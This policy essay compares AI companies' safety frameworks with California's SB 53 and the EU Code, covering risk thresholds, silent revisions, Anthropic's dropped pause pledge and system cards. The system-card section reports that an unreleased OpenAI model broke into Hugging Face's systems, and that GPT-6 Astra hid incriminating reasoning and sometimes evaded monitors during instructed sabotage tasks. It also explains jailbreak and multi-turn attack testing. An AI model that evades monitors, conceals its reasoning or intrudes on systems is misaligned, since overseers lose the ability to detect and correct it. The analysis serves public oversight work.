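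The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy and also decides what it means in unclear cases. An outsider knows whom to hold responsible, but not what test result should have changed the officer's decision. This gap matters less for the first threshold, because Anthropic has promised to keep the safeguards in place anyway. It matters more for the threshold on new kinds of weapon, where Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security. A reader can't predict which result would lead the company to say a model had reached that threshold.

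### How three companies state their thresholds

METR found capability thresholds among the common elements of the twelve frameworks it compared, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now use them differently. The 2023 frameworks had suggested that companies would converge on a simple design, with numbered danger levels and fixed safeguards for each.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capability. The company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

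The legal framework uses three numbered tiers, and Tiers 2 and 3 appear to correspond roughly to High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is useful because the standard could slip a little every year without anyone noticing if each model were compared only with last year's. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and it has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation.

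Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). One of these levels covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The company told Axios that it tests for this partly through studies with human participants. In a 17 April 2026 update to its original announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas, which trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level.

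Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for weapons, one for misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and one for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, though Anthropic's compliance framework covers them.

The research threshold is the most precise. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computation and make training three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. An outsider could estimate the gain from public data, but it would be much harder to work out how much of the acceleration came from automation.

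The companies also take account of their rivals. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to meet that industry-wide standard on its own, because if one careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. But it promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

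That argument may be right, but it makes the framework harder to use as a prediction, because readers need to know what Anthropic believes about other developers' models as well as the facts about its own.

OpenAI's thresholds may soon change again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

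### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to. The authors, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four areas with equal weight:

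- risk identification: how the company finds risks, including ones nobody has listed yet;
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it accepts, and which measurements would show that it had exceeded that amount;
- risk treatment: what safeguards it uses and how it checks them;
- risk governance: who decides, and who checks the people who decide.

Each criterion received a score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary answer. Firm commitments earned more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything for consistency. The team published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

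Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Google DeepMind scored 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's total is the average of its four area scores: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34.

| Area | Median company | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
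| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The peer ceiling combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. It is the score a company would get by copying the best existing answer every time. The typical company could triple its score this way.

None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to discover new categories of risk. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For loss of control, most companies described open research questions instead of safeguards. Governance scores were low because many companies had not adopted practices that others already used. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero.

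Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational standard that goes well beyond SB 53, so a score of 34% is not a failing grade under the law. The scores also depend on what is assessed. They put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also rated companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Third in the Stelling ranking was G42, an Emirati company, and the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write its framework.

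The study also scored companies on their promises, not on their conduct or the quality of those promises. A company could earn credit for having a threshold even if the threshold was far too high, and a careful company with a short document could score badly. The study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy and predates OpenAI's legal framework, so its scores don't apply to the current versions. It is most useful as evidence of how uneven the documents were just before SB 53 took effect.

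### Fixed headings without fixed standards

Critics object that a law that lists ten headings but sets no standard lets a developer comply by promising very little. The scoring study strongly supports this objection. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's framework is a weak commitment because it does not specify what level of assurance its safeguards must provide. Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise, as the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex later showed.

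A company can also remove specific commitments from its framework. xAI's draft framework contained capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. This sequence doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but SB 53's headings would allow another company to publish an equally unspecific framework from the start.

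Supporters of flexible rules, including Anthropic in its 2025 proposal, reply that fixed standards would soon be out of date. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeats his argument that AI regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" and describes the new bill as light-touch.

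AI companies are still working out how to set their thresholds, as their frequent changes show. If legislators had copied Anthropic's 2023 test for self-replication into law, they would have fixed in place part of a system of levels that Anthropic has since largely abandoned. OpenAI has reduced its levels to two, and Google DeepMind has added an earlier stage to its system.

But companies also revise frameworks for reasons other than outdated tests. Anthropic said it made its biggest change, in version 3, because pausing while competitors carried on wouldn't make the world safe. Better evaluation methods would not solve that problem, but a binding standard for every developer might. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. The argument for flexibility is based only on changes in technology, so it can't justify those revisions.

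The argument is also much stronger for some headings than for others. It works for thresholds and tests because nobody yet knows what a good standard would look like, and even the best existing answers scored only 39% in the study's risk analysis area. It works poorly for governance, where the best existing answers scored 75% and the median company 20%. A company could be required to name a responsible officer and to state which attackers its security should stop, when outsiders must review a model, and how quickly it must respond to an incident. These duties won't go out of date in months, and California could have set minimums for all of them in 2025. Minimums wouldn't guarantee good decisions, but they would have prevented companies from saying only that they "may" do these things.

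A law could list the questions a developer must answer about each threshold and leave the answers to the developer. For example, it could require each framework to state whom the model might help, what tools they already have, what evidence would show that the model had crossed the threshold, and what the company would then do. OpenAI already provides the first two for biological weapons. If publishing the details of a test would help attackers, the developer could give those details to a regulator instead.

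The EU Code instead requires "state-of-the-art" methods, a standard that rises as the field improves. Someone then has to judge what the state of the art is, and a company has a strong incentive to say its methods qualify. The Commission's AI Office can develop the expertise to make that judgment. In California the job would fall to the attorney general, whose staff would have to argue about elicitation methods in court.

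SB 53's first heading is a weaker way for the law to keep up with better tests. If standards bodies agree on such tests, developers will have to explain how they "approach" incorporating them into their frameworks, but a developer could comply by explaining that it considered the tests and decided against them.

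## Publishing, redacting and revising a framework

SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the developer, so readers need to be able to see the current text and notice when it changes. The table compares California's rules, taken from Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), with Anthropic's July 2025 text and June 2026 framework.

| | California, SB 53 | Anthropic, July 2025 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
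|---|---|---|---|
| Where to publish | Clearly and conspicuously on the developer's website | On a public website that the developer maintains | Not specified |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Trade secrets, confidential business information, public safety, model security | Trade secrets, public safety, model security, national security, other laws |
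| Marking a redaction | Describe its character and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Identify and justify it briefly | Note its nature |
| Certifying compliance | No certificate | The developer certifies publicly | The developer certifies every year to a government agency |
| Keeping records | Redacted information, for five years | Every version, for at least five years | No rule |
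| Revising | Review every year; publish a materially changed text and a justification within 30 days | The framework must explain how the developer revises it | The framework must explain how the developer revises it |

Suppose a framework includes the score on a biology test at which the developer would start treating a model as dangerous. Under SB 53, the developer could redact the score to protect public safety, but it would have to tell readers what kind of information it had removed and why. It could also leave the score out from the start, since SB 53 doesn't require that level of detail, and then it would have no redaction to explain. A reader may therefore learn less from a vague framework with no redactions than from a detailed one with many.

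Anthropic's 2025 text allowed the widest redactions, since "confidential business information" could cover almost anything a company would rather not publish. The 2026 version removes this ground for redaction. Under it, an independent evaluator also receives the unredacted risk reports and system cards and must publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate.

California does not require a compliance certificate, but it prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company says nothing about its compliance, the state has no statement to check. Requiring a certificate closes that gap by making the company state whether it complies. Neither of Anthropic's proposals requires the responsible officer to sign the certificate.

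California's five-year rule covers only redacted information, so a developer can take down an old framework when it posts a new one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions of its SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, from the site that hosts it.

The 30-day deadline also appears to let a developer work under a changed framework for up to a month before publishing it. Anthropic commits in its voluntary policy to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. The EU Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

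### How much change goes unannounced

A developer can meet all these deadlines and still leave readers unsure what it changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure how often this happens.

Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit. Seven had issued more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, one commitment at a time. Commitments ranged from "we must" to "we may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

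For eight of the twelve revisions, the developer had published its own account of the changes, such as a changelog or an announcement. xAI published nothing of the kind for the other four. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn about each change, and sorted the answers into three groups:

- Announced: Meta wrote in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
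- Partly announced: Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions would become rarer.
- Silent: OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. It replaced this with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, which none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions.

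The eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of them, partly announced 134 and left 118 out. Zhu calculates a strict rate, which treats a partly announced change as undisclosed, and a lenient rate, which doesn't:

Strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 ≈ 64%

Lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Words in the developer's account |
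|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 4,710 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 14,274 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 1,971 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 863 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 358 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 1,353 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 291 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 2,139 |

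Longer explanations of revisions weren't reliably better. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and did worse than Google DeepMind's 358-word explanation of version 3.1. Explanations that listed more separate items tended to do better, but eight revisions are too few to establish this.

A redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked, works much better than a changelog. Anthropic is the only one of these developers that publishes redlines. Zhu found that the redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history left out two of them. Readers still have to work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment.

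Of the 306 existing commitments that developers materially changed, Zhu counts 230 (75%) as weakened, removed or moved out of the framework. Including the 173 new commitments would lower that share to about 48%, so the study doesn't show that frameworks became weaker overall. The study also gives a minor clause the same weight as a promise not to release a dangerous model.

Developers announced weaker commitments less clearly than stronger ones. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings went undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies apparently mentioned the subject of a changed commitment about as often in both cases, but were less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. For example, Google DeepMind changed one threshold from AI progress "substantially accelerating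 (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is harder to check, and announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions.

The strict rate is more reliable than the lenient one. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of classification under Zhu's direction. When later runs disagreed with the results, Zhu re-examined 249 of the 710 entries, and the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. No human other than Zhu classified the changes independently, and the two models that checked a sample were also versions of Claude. They often placed the boundary between "announced" and "partly announced" differently. Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes, which is another reason for other people or another company's model to check the classifications. The study also can't show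 why a developer left a change out.

Zhu found no improvement after SB 53 took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five since then. This comparison is a poor test of the law, partly because the largest of those five revisions is version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which isn't its SB 53 document.

In July 2026 Anthropic noted in its compliance framework's changelog that it had revised its threshold for automated research "to align with updates to" its voluntary policy. Readers learn which threshold changed and Anthropic's reason, but not whether the threshold went up or down. They can't compare the texts to find out, because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions.

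Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. This would take little work, since the people rewriting a framework already have both versions. A regulator would still need to watch for companies that hide an important change among dozens of trivial ones.

Some developers also changed a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced this way. Most of the edits fixed typing or formatting errors, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework to exclude models that only matched the existing frontier.

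### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic removed its 2023 promise to pause in two steps, and announced only the second clearly.

In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the general pledge with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. The company could use faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

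Version 2.0 also widened an escape clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0 let Anthropic do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

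Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still included some commitments to stop. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until it had that security. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. The old policy would also have required protection against theft by governments for more capable models, which version 3.0 made a recommendation for the whole industry.

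Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has the clear lead over competitors described earlier. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained. In the second situation, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about other companies to tell whether either promise applies.

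The company kept its existing safeguards. It also added the periodic risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a public list of safety goals. It grades its own progress on these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

Anthropic's main reason was that its competitors might not pause too. It also argued that its tests had turned out too ambiguous to support a pause. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A pause based on such evidence might have persuaded few governments or rivals to act. Anthropic added that a company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, since RAND describes its highest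 security level as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security those thresholds required ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. He also worried that this prospect was distorting the company's risk assessments, because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold might halt the business.

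Williams and Freund reply that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have shown outsiders that the company took the danger seriously, because it would have required a sacrifice. Anthropic won't achieve the same effect by admitting to high risk in a report while defending a release. They also note that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was, which Karnofsky concedes. Other companies, they add, may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In their view, Anthropic could have offered more in return, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for the release of its most capable models.

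Even so, they came to favour the revision on balance. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would break or use a footnote to avoid.

The reasons Anthropic gave don't all support the same change. Ambiguous tests and distorted incentives are good reasons to rewrite the thresholds, and a requirement that nobody can meet needs changing too. Only the argument about competitors is a reason to give up pausing altogether. That argument may be correct, but it rests on a prediction about how rivals would behave, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in accepting it.

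### What a disclosure law would have changed

If the pledge had been in Anthropic's SB 53 document, the company would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The announcement it published on the day of the change would probably have been enough. SB 53 doesn't require the justification to be convincing, and nobody in the state government has to approve it, so a developer is bound by its framework only until it publishes a new one.

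SB 53 can therefore make the weakening of a commitment visible without preventing it. California's legislature seems to have understood this, since it stated in its findings that it intended to create more transparency, but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" (AGORA).

Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0, of which Anthropic clearly announced 28 and did not announce 27 at all. The company explained the removal of the pause at length but never mentioned deleting a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It published redlines for version 2.2 and for each version after 3.0, but not for 3.0, the largest revision.

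### Freedom to revise

Developers need some freedom to revise because early commitments can turn out to be mistakes. Anthropic later decided that the level of self-replication in its 2023 test didn't warrant level 3 protections. Karnofsky thinks the old policy may also have led Anthropic to put too much effort into protecting model weights and too little into ordinary security work. He argues that when staff find a rule unreasonable, they forget its purpose and just try to satisfy its wording.

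But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, which is also when a company most wants to change the promise. A promise the company can freely revise gives little protection then. Karnofsky argues that a policy can work without being binding, because companies are embarrassed to miss a standard they have set in public. He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons. He is an insider, but his judgement is plausible because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities.

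But embarrassment works only if outsiders notice the change, and the strict rate suggests that they often have to compare the two texts themselves. Readers also need to know what changed to judge each revision on its merits, as Karnofsky wants them to. The argument for letting developers revise their frameworks therefore also supports requiring redlines, lists of changes and permanent access to old versions.

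A law could go a little further and delay changes that weaken a commitment, without forbidding them. For example, it could require developers to publish a weaker commitment 30 days before it takes effect, whereas California gives them until 30 days afterwards. It could also hold any model already in testing to the old version. Employees, customers and legislators would then have time to object. Developers could still correct a bad test or an unworkable deadline, and urgent fixes could be exempt from the delay.

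Binding individual companies to their own promises to pause is harder to justify. If Anthropic is right about its competitors, a law that did this would penalise the developer that had promised the most and encourage the others to promise less. A duty to pause that applied to every covered developer would avoid that problem, but it would not settle which test results should trigger a pause.

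## What a system card contains and when it is due

A developer explains in its framework how it will judge its models, and reports in a system card how it judged one of them and what it decided. System cards have no agreed format. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, Google published model cards and Microsoft published "Transparency Notes", with no common structure.

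### From a test to a published card

The developer first chooses a risk and a threat model. One of Anthropic's threat models in 2025 was a person using Claude to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The company tested this in a controlled trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

The developer then chooses which version of the model to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes "snapshots" taken during training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Tests on the helpful-only version show what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past every filter, while tests on the released version show what ordinary users can get. For the 2025 trial, Anthropic removed the safeguards.

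Next, testers try to bring out the model's full ability and score the result. In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps.

The score needs a baseline, so a control group did the same task with only basic internet resources. In its Claude 4 system card, Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for people who used Claude Opus 4:

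Uplift = 63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

Someone still has to decide how much uplift would be dangerous. After this test and others, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the company's level 3 protections, so it applied them as a precaution.

Safeguards need separate tests, in which red-teamers attack the product as users will receive it. The developer then knows what the model can do without safeguards and how hard it is to make it do the same things with them in place. The developer considers both results when deciding whether to release the model.

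Finally, staff summarise the work and redact what could help an attacker or a competitor. Summarising can remove far more than redaction, because a developer can cut a forty-page internal report to one paragraph without telling readers what is missing.

### What the laws require

The table compares the system card in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal with its nearest equivalents, California's transparency report and the EU Code's Model Report.

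| | California, SB 53 | EU Code | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When due | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | By the time the model reaches the EU market; the developer may send an interim report and complete it within 15 business days | At general release, if the model is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards |
| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The public |
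| Facts about the model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Architecture, training, capabilities, tendencies and the differences between versions | Capabilities, limitations, and intended and observed behaviour |
| Tests | Large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results | Full results, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs | A summary of methods and results |
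| Outside testers | How far they were involved | Their reports where available, or a justification for having none | Covered by a separate duty |
| Reasons for release | None | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, and what would undermine that reasoning | How deployment changes earlier public risk assessments |

A smaller frontier developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing the basic facts and a way to contact it, without mentioning any safety tests.

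California's SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments, but not to say which version of the model it tested, how hard it tried to elicit dangerous abilities, what baseline it used or what score it would have considered worrying. If a company wrote only that it had assessed the model under its framework, found the catastrophic risk acceptable and involved one outside evaluator, a court would have little basis in the statute for rejecting the summary, as with a vague framework. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to match industry best practice, and it accepts a system card in place of a separate report if the card contains the required information.

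Voluntary cards often cover much more. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. The chapters on the Responsible Scaling Policy and cyber capability, which overlap most with what California requires, take up about 45 pages. Another 49 pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The rest covers subjects such as child safety, political bias and performance on office work.

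Some of the extra material is unflattering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared in one set of tests. Those tests covered coding and computer use without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. SB 53 probably wouldn't require Anthropic to disclose this result, because most malicious requests fall far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

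Companies differ in how much information they volunteer. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. But length is a poor measure of quality, and benchmark results also help sell the product. If California wanted to raise its minimum, requiring a page on the method of each important test could do more good than requiring a 200-page document.

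### One finding in the Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic has two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for new kinds. It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic needs more evidence to rule out CB-2 than to treat the model as CB-1. Treating the model as CB-1 commits Anthropic to protecting it, so a mistake would mainly inconvenience legitimate biologists. If Anthropic wrongly rules out CB-2, it has released a model that could stand in for one of the rare experts a weapons team needs.

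In the card's executive summary, Anthropic argues for the CB-2 conclusion by comparison with an earlier model:

1. Mythos 5.1 had weaknesses that disqualified it from CB-2.
2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and did not improve on several of those weaknesses.
3. Opus 5.5 therefore remains limited as a substitute for scarce human expertise.

This argument is sensible because a few serious weaknesses can outweigh a high average: a model can score well on many biology tests and still fail at something a specialist must be able to do. The argument would fail if a team could cover those weaknesses with other software or a less specialised scientist. The summary doesn't identify the weaknesses, so someone who reads only the summary can't judge how easily a team could do this.

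Much of the evidence for the first step is in the Mythos 5.1 card, published three weeks earlier. Anthropic ran human-led and automated tests for that model. Two of the automated tests for CB-2 involved designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered protein shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would still package genetic material. These are proxies for the skills of a specialist who designs new biological agents. Anthropic said it held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The Opus 5.5 summary omits this caveat, although its conclusion depends on the earlier judgement and must be at least as uncertain.

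A reader comparing these verdicts with older ones also has to check whether the threshold has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the threshold for new kinds of weapon. Two cards could therefore both place a model below the threshold while using different thresholds.

Outside testers contributed to the card, but the best-documented contribution concerned a different risk. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's programming interface for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic writes that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about AI research.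 METR says it did not try to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its work can't support the CB-2 conclusion, though a reader who sees only that METR tested the model before release might assume that it does.

The last part of the finding is the choice of safeguards. Anthropic says it is deploying Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% after release to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could serve good or bad ends. The summary doesn't specify whether "the same" means the safeguards at Fable 5's launch or the looser ones from August. Biologists whose work the safeguards still block can apply for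 wider access through a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

### OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic had to show that Opus 5.5 lacked an ability, but OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the relevant threshold, so it had to show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, that Astra is its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

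Part of OpenAI's evidence comes from "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. One test used a fixed set of these prompts, half of them from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training. This helps to show whether Astra learned to resist attacks in general or only the ones it was trained on.

In a harder test, attackers could adapt over several turns and try again. Astra passed only if it withheld unsafe help in every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of resisting 100 attempts would be:

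0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A 99% success rate can therefore be poor protection against a persistent attacker. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that also protect the public product, so the results describe one layer of the defence.

OpenAI also reports a finding that weakens its case. It monitors Astra partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly when it told the model to evade them, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than the older model overall. It also concedes that it needs monitoring methods that don't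 depend on the chain of thought. Policymakers can learn from this finding that one of the listed safeguards may be getting weaker as models improve. SB 53's short list would not clearly have required OpenAI to disclose that.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* gives the main points in a few pages and refers readers to the full card. OpenAI has kept editing the card since release, and by 29 September its change log had six entries. One corrected health results from a misconfigured test, and another recorded the removal of a chart that had caused confusion. Anthropic also added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 card after publication, to clarify that, as before, it had not trained on the model's chain of thought. Anyone citing a card should therefore give the version's date.

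### What triggers a new card

On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. California allows this in principle, since a developer can publish the required information as part of a larger document. The appendix would still have to contain everything on the state's list and appear by the time each model is released.

SB 53 requires a report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase. It leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial, so a developer that sets a higher threshold will owe fewer reports.

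Before SB 53, companies could decide that a model didn't need a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, that explanation would work only if the model fell below the computation threshold, regardless of whether it was the company's best model.

Anthropic says it publishes a system card each time it releases a model, and it has done so even for small upgrades. In the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic explained that its policy required no new tests for Opus 4.1 because the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, but it ran some automated tests anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a model that does not advance the company's capability frontier, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes one that is not more capable overall than Fable 5.

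The June 2026 proposal would require less than this. Under its detailed provision, a card is due only if the new model is materially more capable in one of four risk categories than anything the developer has deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. Anthropic describes the requirement more broadly in its introduction to the transparency rules, where it writes that developers should publish a card "whenever they release a covered model or add a major new capability".

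Sonnet 5 would probably not have needed a card under that provision, and it is unclear whether even Opus 5.5 would have. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 on biology, at or slightly above it on AI research, and equal or better on every cyber test in the card. The requirement would depend on whether a lawyer considered those gains "material". The narrower trigger saves work on minor releases, but it also lets the developer decide that a model is unremarkable before outsiders have seen the results. It would be safer to require a short card for every release and a full one for models that meet the test.

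The provision also applies only to models for general access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 only to selected partners and published a card for it, which its own proposal would not have required. California's law would treat the release as a deployment, because deployment there includes making a model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

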